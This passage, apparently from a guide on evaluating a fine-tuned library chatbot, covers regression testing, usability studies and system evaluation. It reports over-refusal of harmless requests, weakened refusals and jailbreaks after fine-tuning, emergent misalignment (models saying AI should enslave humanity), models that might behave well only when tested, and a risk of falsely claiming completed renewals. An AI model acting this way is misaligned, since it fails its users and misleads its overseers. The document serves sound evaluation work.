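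Kirouane and Petrocheilos caught another shared fault by rerunning a result they already knew. While evaluating the reinforcement learning stage, they retested the model from before that stage and found that only 1.1 per cent of its answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 24 per cent in the earlier test. They rescored the old answers and got 24.1 per cent, so the scoring program was sound. The software that generated the new answers had turned the model's reasoning off by default, without a warning. The library's developer can guard against this by retesting the old adapter alongside every new one. If the old adapter's score has moved by more than the noise floor, something in the test has changed, and comparing the new adapter with last month's results would be misleading.

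## What else did the fine-tuning change?

All the tests so far have used library questions, but the chat page will get other requests too. A reader might write in Polish, paste in a long letter from the council, want help with homework, or ask for something no model should provide. Very few of the 4,000 staff replies deal with requests like these, yet training on those replies may have changed how the model handles such requests.

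### Why one task affects the others

A language model doesn't keep a separate set of weights for library questions. Suppose one small training step makes reply $y$ to question $x$ more probable. To a first approximation, the log-probability of some other reply $y'$ to an unrelated prompt $x'$ changes by

$$\Delta \ln p(y'\mid x')\approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ln p(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta \ln p(y\mid x),$$

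where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each gradient lists how sensitive a log-probability is to each weight. The change is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles, and ordinary training does nothing to keep them that way. The loss counts only the staff's replies, so a step that damages the model's Polish costs nothing as long as it makes those replies more probable.

LoRA doesn't confine the change to library questions either, because the adapter acts on every input. At rank 64, the adapter's matrix $A$ responds to only 64 of the 4,096 directions in which the input can vary. But a randomly oriented input would still have about 1.6 per cent of its squared length in those directions, so the adapter has some effect on nearly every prompt.

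In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Activations are the intermediate values that a model computes as it reads a prompt. The shifts on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts were fairly similar. Library questions can't reveal a shift on unrelated prompts, whether there are ten or 2,000 of them, because they all test the behavior that the training was meant to produce.

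### Lost abilities

Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 model could read inputs of up to 262,144 tokens (256k). The first round of supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) used texts of at most 16,384 tokens. Xu and colleagues tested the model at each stage on RULER, a benchmark in which models must find and combine facts planted in long texts.

| Length of text | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After an extra long-text stage | Released model |
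|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k tokens | 85.9 | 83.1 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| 32k | 76.1 | 56.9 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| 128k | 61.5 | 18.9 | 59.5 | 61.1 |
| 256k | 54.8 | 8.3 | 44.9 | 50.5 |

A developer who tested only at 8k would have seen a loss of less than 3 points. Xu and colleagues explain that training on short texts biases a model's attention towards nearby words. They countered this with another round of fine-tuning that included texts of up to the full length. At 256k, the 70-billion-parameter model's score also fell, from 51.0 to 12.0, and then recovered to 43.9. The library's 4,000 short replies amount to far less training, so its model may lose much less, but only a test with long inputs can show whether it does.

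A model's average score can rise even when its score on one benchmark falls sharply. When the 8B Apertus model reasoned before answering, its score on the coding benchmark HumanEval fell from 51.4 to 26.2 over the later training stages, while its average over all the development benchmarks in that mode rose from 50.0 to 55.1. With reasoning off, its HumanEval score stayed near 85 throughout. Even in reasoning mode, the model may not have forgotten how to program, since its score on a second coding benchmark rose slightly. As with the Greek models' apparent loss of common sense, someone should read the model's answers before attributing the drop to forgetting.

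Between versions 1.0 and 1.5, the 8B model's ChrF score for translating English into Serbian, written in Cyrillic, fell from 54.9 to 8.2, though the update involved much more than fine-tuning. Its score for Croatian, a very similar language written in the Latin alphabet, stayed at 58. ChrF counts shared characters, so the new model is probably writing Serbian in Latin letters. Many Serbian readers could still read the translations, but they would be unsuitable for a library that had promised Cyrillic.

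### Weakened refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with things like crimes and weapons. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that later training easily undoes this. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, then gave them 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the providers' own policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples that taught absolute obedience but contained no toxic content had much the same effect on both models.

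Qi and colleagues' third experiment matters most for the library. Fine-tuning on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, with no harmful intent or content, also weakened the refusals, though to a lesser extent. The researchers suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to be harmless.

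A later paper, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), reviews more specific explanations. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, a refusal might depend on the model starting with "I'm sorry", and the library's data could do harm simply because 4,000 staff replies that start with "Thank you for your message" teach it to start differently. Another is that safety training depends on a small share of the weights, which later training can easily disturb.

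Fraser and colleagues tested whether the damage depends on the content of the training data or whether any fine-tuning would cause it. They kept the questions from two harmless datasets but replaced the human answers with the starting model's own. Training on these did far less damage than training on the human answers, and with one dataset the first pass even made the model slightly safer. So the damage comes mainly from training on text that is new to the model. This is a problem for the library, which wants its model to learn the staff's way of writing.

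The size of the loss is hard to predict. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that it varied with the model, the language of the training data and the language of the test. A library that tests refusals only in English may therefore miss a loss in Polish. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning audio models on harmless but specially filtered recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single figures to as much as 87 per cent. The models could still detect internally that a request was harmful, but they no longer refused it. Asking the library's model whether a request is dangerous would therefore be a poor way to find out whether it would refuse that request.

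### Refusing harmless requests

Training can also make a model too cautious. OR-Bench consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and Xu and colleagues tested every stage of Apertus 1.5 on its hardest part. The 8B model refused 3.6 per cent of these requests after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5 per cent after the alignment stages. For the 70B model, the figures were 2.9 and 67.6 per cent. Most of the rise came with preference training, which was also the stage that most improved the models' conversation.

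Xu and colleagues point out that a model may be right to refuse some of these prompts, so they report the trend and don't treat 81.5 per cent as the true rate of excessive refusal. Still, justified refusals can't explain all of such a steep rise. More frequent refusals also didn't make the model hard to misuse. The released 8B model complied with only 1.3 per cent of direct harmful requests in one benchmark, but 31.5 per cent of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) succeeded.

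A library needs some of the added caution. When asked about invented people and things, version 1.5 of the 8B model declined to answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for version 1.0. But a library also gets innocent questions about poisons in Agatha Christie, the history of the atomic bomb and how to talk to a teenager about drugs.

### Broad changes of disposition

A model's disposition is its stable tendencies, such as accepting correction or telling the truth when a lie would be easier. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could change a model's disposition in ways not obviously connected with the training data. After they trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes, it sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humanity or by expressing a willingness to kill. They named this emergent misalignment. Training on the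 same code had little effect when the examples presented the code as teaching material.

Misaligned answers were less common in the original experiment than its fame suggests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that they made up 20 per cent of answers on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code, with secure code as the control. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, including one about what it would do to somebody who had betrayed its trust. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became reliably more misaligned with both training seeds. Three others did so with one seed.

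Misalignment also tended to appear late, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, an earlier checkpoint kept at least 90 per cent of the skill and showed no statistically significant misalignment. That test can miss some misalignment, because a difference can be real without being statistically significant. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3 per cent of its original value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 per cent of the task performance.

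Other replications have found similar results. Dickson (2025) found misaligned answers in 0.68 per cent of cases across nine open models trained on insecure code, compared with 0.07 per cent without that training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that in Dickson's study even the models trained on the "educational" version, which was supposed to be a clean control, did worse than the untouched ones.

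An 8-billion-parameter model can still be at risk, because the risk depends on the topic of the data as well as the model's size. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice has affected models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. There is also some evidence of a common mechanism across models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work that found similar misalignment-related directions in the activations of separately trained models, and reports that activations at three shared locations can partly replace each other across models.

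### Kaplan's instrument

Rates below 1 per cent are very hard to compare. A study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent. Kaplan set out to build a test of disposition with a stated precision.

The test is built from questions called stems, each about one tendency, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. Another model writes six paraphrases of each stem. There are 30 stems on self-interest (whether the model turns down resources or access it doesn't need) and 30 on accepting human oversight, plus 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A language model sorts the replies into categories. On self-interest, only a clear refusal of the extra resources counts as aligned, so hedging counts against the model. Kaplan treats each stem's paraphrases as one group when calculating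 the error.

In the null test, every model answers every question twice, and the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. The 95 per cent interval for the difference on self-interest excluded zero for two of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't, on 6,000 medical questions. In some versions all the answers were correct, and in others a fixed share gave subtly harmful advice. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the share of harmful advice varied. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers on self-interest, compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

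| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

Qwen looked unchanged with reasoning on until 90 per cent of its training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily larger changes as the harmful share rose. Its medical answers followed the same pattern. When 75 per cent of the training data was harmful, the model gave harmful advice on 2 per cent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 per cent with it off. Measurements of the model's internal activations also changed with the harmful share, although training only on correct advice changed them too.

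**Bounds on what the test could miss.** Kaplan reports the smallest shift that each comparison would detect 80 per cent of the time. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. When a comparison finds no shift, an equivalence bound gives how large a shift could still be there. For Qwen at 75 per cent with reasoning on, the bound was 3 points either way.

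"Unchanged" is therefore slightly too strong. Readings also differed by up to 3 points between servers, and Kaplan had discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. In another experiment, which cut long reasoning short instead of discarding it, there was a shift of about 4 points at the same dose. These differences are all far smaller than the 30-point shift with reasoning off.

A little reasoning hid most of the shift. At 75 per cent, the shift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with 256 tokens of reasoning. Meaningless filler may also have hidden some of it, but less. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model wasn't concealing misaligned reasoning behind aligned answers. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning allows the original safety training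 to take effect again. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The library's staff replies contain no reasoning either, so reasoning could hide side effects of its fine-tuning in the same way.

Training on the correct advice also made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. Compared with the models before fine-tuning, refusal rates fell by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, and the Llama drop is about the smallest that 35 questions can detect, but both results agree with what Qi and colleagues found in 2023.

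The study covers only two small models, two training topics (the other was financial advice) and three kinds of behavior, all in chat. The results for most doses come from a single training run each, so the jump between 75 and 90 per cent could fall elsewhere in a repeat. Kaplan chose the reference margins for the bounds after seeing data. The questions also look like test questions, so a model that deliberately behaved well in tests would pass. These results don't justify applying the 75 per cent figure to another model, but testing with reasoning off takes little effort, and at these doses it completely changed the verdict.

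### A regression suite for the library

A regression is a loss of something an earlier version did well, and a regression suite is a fixed set of tests run after every change to check for such losses. The library can't test everything its model could do before, but it can list what readers might plausibly ask on the page and add the few failures that would be serious even if rare.

| Group | Example | Largest tolerated loss |
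|---|---|---|
| Long inputs | Find one date in the longest text the page accepts | 5 points |
| Other languages | Library questions in each language readers use, answered in the right language and script | 5 points |
| Everyday skills | Add up fines, count days, answer in three sentences when asked | 5 points |
| Harmful requests | Prohibited requests, in English and other languages; the model must refuse | 3 points |
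| Harmless requests that sound harmful | Books about poisons for a crime writer; the model must help | 5 points |
| Conduct | Admits to being a program; keeps to a correct answer when a reader objects | 3 points |

The conduct group should include one risk specific to this training data. In their replies, staff often say things like "I've renewed that for you" because they have done it. A model trained on those replies may learn to claim renewals it has no means of making, and readers who believe it could be fined.

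**The main baseline is the original starting model, run in the same system on the same server.** Comparing each adapter only with the previous one would miss small losses that add up. If each of five retrainings lowers the score on harmful requests by 2 points, each stays within a 3-point limit, but the model ends up 10 points worse. Kaplan's baseline, a version fine-tuned on harmless data, isolates the effect of the harmful content but hides any loss of refusals that fine-tuning itself may cause. The library would need such a version only to find the cause of a loss, by training a second adapter without the suspect examples.

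A relative limit isn't enough if the starting model was already poor. For harmful requests and conduct, the library should also set a minimum score that any version has to reach.

**A group passes if the data rule out a loss as large as the limit.** This is the one-sided relative of the equivalence test, and the usual sample sizes for it are too small here. If each of six independent groups gives an unchanged model an 80 per cent chance of passing, the model passes all six only 26 per cent of the time. The developer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. To give an unchanged model an 80 per cent chance of passing the whole suite, each group needs about

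$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.79)^2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

questions, where $m$ is the tolerated loss and $p_d$ is the share of questions on which the two models' results differ. With a limit of 5 points and a $p_d$ of 10 per cent, that is about 470 questions. With a limit of 3 points and a $p_d$ of 5 per cent, it is about 660. Paraphrases don't count in full, since in Kaplan's data they multiplied the variance by up to three.

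These numbers are practical because people don't have to grade most of the answers. A program can check dates, sums and alphabets. An LLM judge can easily sort refusals from compliance. Kaplan's judge agreed with the reviewers on 71 of 72 replies. The developer still has to read the answers that only the new model got wrong.

**The suite has to run in every setting that readers will use.** If the page turns reasoning off at busy times to save money, the library needs results with reasoning on and off, and each setting has to pass separately. A compressed copy on a cheaper machine also needs its own results and has to pass separately. The starting model has to run in each setting too, so that the comparison still isolates the adapter's effect.

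If the model fails a group of tests, the developer can try an earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate, or mix in examples of the lost ability, as the Apertus team did with long texts. The developer then has to rerun the whole suite, because the repair is more training on the same shared weights.

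## How is the user interface evaluated?

Suppose the library's model passes its regression suite. A reader asks how to keep a book for longer, and the model correctly replies that she can renew it online or by calling the desk. The phone option is in the fourth paragraph, and her phone shows only the first two. She doesn't use websites much, so she gives up and returns the book, even though a grader who read the whole reply would have passed it.

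The developer is unlikely to find this problem by typing into the chat page, because they already know that the reply continues below the edge of the screen. This kind of test is weak evidence about the model, and it is also weak evidence about the interface because only the developer is using the page.

The library needs a different test for each of three kinds of interface fault. Part of the interface may malfunction, such as a link that doesn't open. A page can also work as designed and still confuse people. Or people may find the page easy to use but believe a wrong answer because nothing on the page gave them reason to doubt it.

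### Functional faults

| Fault | Test | The page passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Lost conversation history | Ask when Eastgate closes on Saturday, then "And on Sunday?" | The second reply is about Eastgate |
| Cut-off answer | Ask for the hours of all six branches | The model ended the reply itself and the page shows all of it |
| Missing source | Ask about late fees | The link opens the page that states the fee |
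| Broken error message | Stop the model's server in the middle of a reply | The page admits the failure, keeps the question and gives the desk's number |
| Poor access for disabled users | Use the page by keyboard alone, with a screen reader, and with text at double size | The tester can ask a question, read the reply and open its source each time |

These tests have definite results, so a program that controls a web browser can run most of them after every update. Automated checkers also catch some access problems, such as unlabelled buttons and pale text. They can't check whether a reply that appears word by word makes sense when a screen reader reads it aloud, so a daily screen reader user should try the page.

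The developer should also send some of the test questions through the chat page. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven commercial systems, both through the companies' chat pages and through their APIs, the connections other programs use to call a model. Accuracy was 3.4 points lower on average through the chat pages. Repeated runs agreed 94.8 per cent of the time through the chat pages and 96.9 per cent through the APIs. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5 points through the API but narrowly lost to it through the chat page.

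Wang and colleagues removed formatting before grading, so formatting doesn't explain the accuracy gap between the API and the chat pages. Adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts made the API answers about as inconsistent as those from the chat pages, but it didn't close the accuracy gap. They couldn't confirm that the API and the chat pages used exactly the same version of each model, which might explain some of the difference.

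The library runs its own server, so its developer can check this by comparing the page with a direct call to the model, using the same prompt, search results and settings. At temperature 0, both should give the same text, apart from the small rounding effects described earlier. If the page's answers are consistently worse, something between the text box and the model is changing the question or the reply.

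### Watching visitors use the page

A usability test shows whether people can do what they came to do. The library might recruit ten visitors who have never used the chat page. The group should include an older reader, someone whose first language isn't English, a screen reader user and a few people on phones.

Each task describes a situation without suggesting what to type. "You have a library book at home and need it for two more weeks. Find out what to do" is a good task. "Ask how to renew a book" is a bad one, because it supplies the word that the search recognises best. An observer asks the visitor to think aloud, doesn't help, and records four things:

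- **Completion.** The visitor says what they would now do, and the observer compares this with an answer written beforehand. Visitors who give up count separately from those who finish with a wrong answer and think they have succeeded. The second outcome is worse, because somebody who gives up will probably ask at the desk.
- **Time.** A few people usually take much longer than the rest, so the median is more informative than the average. Thinking aloud slows people down, so a comparison of times needs separate sessions without it.
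- **Errors.** These include typing the question into the website's search box, or reading the hours for the wrong branch.
- **What the visitor expected.** Somebody who clicks a link to the renewal rules and waits for the book to renew has misunderstood what the page can do.

The visitors should also do similar tasks on the library's ordinary website, half of them starting with the website and half with the chat page. Otherwise the library can't tell whether the chat page is better than a plain list of opening hours.

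Afterwards, the visitors can fill in the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire that John Brooke devised in the 1980s. It has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as finding the system easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable. If $s_i$ is the rating of statement $i$, the score is

$$\text{SUS}=2.5\left[\sum_{i\ \text{odd}}(s_i-1)+\sum_{i\ \text{even}}(5-s_i)\right].$$

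A visitor who rates the odd statements 4, 5, 4, 4 and 3 and the even ones 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2 gives the interface 15 points from each group, for a score of 75. The scale runs from 0 to 100, but the score isn't a percentage. The average system scores about 68.

If the ten visitors average 75 with a standard deviation of 20, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 61 to 89, so the page could be better or worse than average. The scale also measures only opinion, so a visitor who got a clear, friendly but wrong answer may give the page full marks.

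### How many visitors are enough?

People often say that five users are enough for a usability test. The claim comes from the clean-sheet formula, turned round. If a problem affects each user with probability $q$, then $n$ independent users all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$, and the chance that at least one of them runs into it is

$$P(\text{found})=1-(1-q)^n.$$

In 1993 Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer found that $q$ averaged about 0.31 across a set of software projects. With that value, five users find $1-0.69^5$, or 84 per cent, of the problems. The figure drops quickly when problems are rarer:

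| Share of users affected | Chance that five users find the problem | Users needed for an 84% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 18 |
| 5% | 23% | 36 |
| 1% | 5% | 183 |

Even an average of 0.31 doesn't guarantee that five users will find 84 per cent of the problems, because some problems affect more users than others. If half of the page's problems affect 60 per cent of users and the other half affect 2 per cent, the average is still 0.31, but five users will find 99 per cent of the common problems and only 10 per cent of the rare ones, or 54 per cent overall. The developer can't get a reliable value of $q$ from the test either, because any problem that turns up among five users has affected at least one in five of them, and problems that nobody met don't enter the average.

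If 3 per cent of the library's visitors use a screen reader, a test with five randomly chosen visitors has only a 14 per cent chance of including one of them. A page that is unusable with a screen reader would therefore usually pass, so the library should deliberately invite someone who uses one.

A small test can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, just like a bad answer in a spot check. If two of five visitors can't find the link to the rules, the link needs fixing, but the share of all readers who would miss it could be anywhere from 5 to 85 per cent. Testing five people, fixing the problems they found and then testing five new people is usually better than testing ten people on a page that the developer already knows is faulty. To measure a completion rate, the library needs a larger sample and a page that doesn't change during the test.

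*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In the first, the researchers watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT, and noticed that explanations, sources and contradictions affected whether people believed it. They then measured those effects in an experiment with 308 people.

### Do people accept wrong answers?

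*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes overreliance as a behavior, such as accepting a wrong output. Underreliance is the opposite failure, such as rejecting a correct one. Asking visitors how much they trust the page measures neither, because people may distrust a chatbot and still follow its answers to save time.

The library needs to know what share of wrong answers visitors accept and what share of right answers they reject. An ordinary test may produce too few wrong answers to measure how often visitors accept them, so researchers plant some. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) put errors modeled on common failures into four of ten statements that a chatbot made about a dataset. In two of the four, the chatbot's code gave the right result but the statement misreported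 it. In the other two, the code skipped a step, such as limiting the data to people aged 45 to 70.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or links to sources.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
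|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether or not it was right. When answers had explanations but no sources, people rated the justification for wrong answers about as highly as for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Sources helped people agree with right answers and reject wrong ones, although people opened them in only about a quarter of cases. These results support linking each answer on the library's page to the rule behind it.

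People who saw only a bare answer agreed with more wrong answers than right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong without help, so many participants would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't show whether people relied on the chatbot or already shared its opinion. Some studies therefore record people's own answers first and count how often they switch. Counting is also harder when a reply is partly right, so the library should record which claim a visitor acted on.

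Expertise only partly protects users from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

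The page has to help the library's readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Making them suspicious of everything wouldn't help. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better when its answers were correct and worse when they were incorrect.

The library could show each of 20 visitors ten answers, three of which contain faults that error analysis found in the real system, such as citing the abolished late fee. Suppose the visitors accept 39 of the 60 wrong answers (65 per cent) and reject 14 of the 140 right ones (10 per cent). If the live page gives 300 answers a week and 30 contain a wrong fact, about 20 readers a week will believe one. If clearer links led readers to accept only 55 per cent of wrong answers, three fewer would be misled each week. The developer would have to remove 15 per cent of the model's errors to get the same benefit.

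These figures are rough, since they come from 20 people and a few kinds of error. They may also be too optimistic, because people who see three errors in ten answers probably check more carefully than people who rarely see one. The observer has to correct every planted error before the visitor leaves.

### A model alone and people using it

The most direct way to measure what an interface and its users add or lose is to test the same questions with the model alone, people alone, and people using the model. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) did this for 396 benchmark questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. The main study gave each of 650 people either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Participants had to chat with the model but could ask it anything. They received 10 cents for each correct answer on top of their pay.

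When the models answered alone, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than the smaller model. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points, or 5 if they first tried each question themselves. In maths, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People with the smaller model did no worse in maths than that model alone, partly because they caught some of its mistakes. A developer who chose between the two models by benchmark score would overestimate how much the choice affects users' accuracy.

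Much of the drop in accuracy came from what people typed. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person ended with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 trials. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36 per cent of these conversations, and a wrong answer or no clear answer in the rest. People often left out essential information or asked a related but different question. Only a third of all conversations in the study followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the person copies the question, the model answers and the person submits that answer.

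The model still did more good than harm. When people tried each question before using it, it helped them correct 54 per cent of their wrong answers, but they changed 10 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones.

Replacing the visitors with a language model that imitates them would be cheaper. Chang and colleagues also tried this, and found that the imitation made too few of the mistakes people make. Fine-tuning it on real conversations raised the correlation between its accuracy and that of real users, both working with GPT-4o on new questions, from 0.41 to 0.63. The library has no such conversations to train on, so it needs real visitors.

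Professionals can also fail to benefit from a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who had a language model scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

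The gap was much wider in a study of the public by Bean and colleagues at Oxford. They gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, as a control group, any source they liked. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9 per cent of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent and did no better than the control group. The participants weren't ill and the models dated from 2024, so the figures may not apply to real patients using current models.

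Hua and colleagues argue that part of the problem arises before the stage most tests examine, when a patient describes symptoms vaguely and the model answers before learning the important facts. They wrote four cases that start with messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it" and reveal the danger later, which in that case is a possible blood clot. In 9 of 12 runs with three 2026 models, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. When the models were instructed to ask questions first, none of the first replies gave such advice. The models still didn't reliably ask about the decisive facts, and the patients were scripted, so the experiment doesn't show that real people would be safer. The library could try a similar instruction, because readers who ask about opening hours often don't name a branch.

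Another study reported that ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blame the exam format, in which the model had to pick one of four letters and couldn't ask questions. On an asthma case, three of their five models chose emergency care in 0 to 24 per cent of trials when they had to pick a letter, but recommended it every time when they answered in their own words. Across all 17 cases, though, patient-style messages without the exam format raised accuracy only from 63.6 to 70.1 per cent. The experiment had no human users and didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so it doesn't explain the Oxford result. It is still a good reason to let the library's visitors say in their own words what they would do, instead of choosing from a list.

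### Five testers at a railway engineering company

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026) describe a project much like the library's. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model and connected it to a search over three railway specifications, one of them 701 pages long. Their web page showed the retrieved passages next to each answer. Five users who had no experience of generative AI and knew nothing about the design rated the answers from 1 to 4. They also used the page as they would at work and reported anything odd.

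The first round found several faults. Answers got worse after about three exchanges, which a test of single questions would have missed. A default message meant for irrelevant questions appeared when it shouldn't have, and the page garbled tables and long passages. The team could act on each report without knowing how many engineers the fault would affect.

The paper describes two rounds of testing but reports ratings for three releases. The share of answers with the lowest rating fell from 44 to 30 and then 15 per cent, while the share with the highest rose from 23 to 39 and then 62 per cent. The stated average for the first release, 1.25, must be an error, because the reported shares give an average of 2.22. The later averages, 2.69 and 3.21, match their shares. Ratings therefore rose by about half a point each time, and the first improvement was much smaller than the paper suggests.

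The improvement over all three releases is probably real, but the ratings don't show what caused it. The third release changed how the software handled tables and also replaced the fine-tuned model with a newer one. Russo and colleagues didn't compare the software with other tools or with searching the documents by hand, and they acknowledge the lack of a baseline as a critical limitation.

The evidence about the interface is weaker. The testers had no set tasks for it, and nobody measured task completion or time taken. They reported no interface faults after the first round, but by then they knew the page, and they had a manual. Even with five new users, there would be a 17 per cent chance that none of them encountered a problem that affects 30 per cent of people.

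The study also didn't measure how much the testers relied on the answers, although a wrong answer about railway safety is dangerous mainly if an engineer believes it. The page already showed the passages an engineer would need to catch an error, so the team could have planted a few wrong answers beside those passages and counted how many the testers accepted.

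## How is the whole system evaluated, before and after release?

Testing the model and the chat page separately can miss faults in everything that connects them. Suppose that since the first spot check, the library has added a filter that stops prohibited requests and a tool that looks up a reader's loans but can't change them. A logged-in reader types, "When is *The Poisoner's Handbook* due back, and can I keep it longer?"

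### One question through the system

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | It lets the question through | It reacts to "poisoner" and blocks the question |
| Search | It finds the renewal rules | It finds last year's rules |
| Prompt assembly | It joins the system prompt, rules, conversation and question | It cuts off the end of the rules to save space |
| Model, first call | It requests the reader's loans | It guesses a date instead |
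| Tool | It returns the due date | It times out and returns an empty list |
| Model, second call | It writes the reply | It treats the empty list as "no loans" |
| Output check | It compares the date in the reply with the tool's | It rejects a correct date written in words |
| Display | It shows the reply and its source | It links to the wrong rule |

Most of these faults end in a fluent reply or a polite refusal, and neither shows which step caused the fault. The software should therefore save a trace of each question, a record of what every step received and returned. The trace should also include the versions of the model, system prompt, filter and search index.

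### Why part scores don't add up to a system score

Suppose the filter is right on 95 per cent of questions, the search on 92 per cent and the model on 97 per cent. If any wrong step spoils the answer and the steps fail independently, the system succeeds with probability

$$0.95\times 0.92\times 0.97 = 0.85.$$

Real faults are seldom independent. A badly misspelt question, for example, can make both the filter and the search fail. The system succeeds on 92 per cent of questions if the failures overlap as much as possible, and on 84 per cent (100 − 5 − 8 − 3) if they never overlap. Assuming independence therefore gives a result close to the worst case.

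How the developer measured each step can matter more than the overlap. The model's 97 per cent probably came from prompts containing one correct passage. If the real search adds four irrelevant passages and the model's score drops to 90 per cent, the whole system's score drops to 79 per cent. Multiplying the scores is only reliable if the developer measures each step on questions that the earlier steps handled correctly, using the inputs those steps produce.

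Recovery steps raise the system's score. If the system detects 60 per cent of its failed searches, and a reworded search then works half the time, the search step succeeds on 94.4 per cent of questions and the whole system succeeds on 87 per cent.

An output check involves more of a trade-off, because it stops some good answers along with the bad ones. Out of 1,000 questions, the original system answers 848 well and 152 badly. Suppose the check stops half of the bad answers and 3 per cent of the good ones, and refers those readers to the desk. Readers now see 823 good answers and 76 bad ones, and 101 get a referral. The share of questions answered well falls from 85 to 82 per cent, but the share of good answers among those that readers see rises from 85 to 92 per cent.

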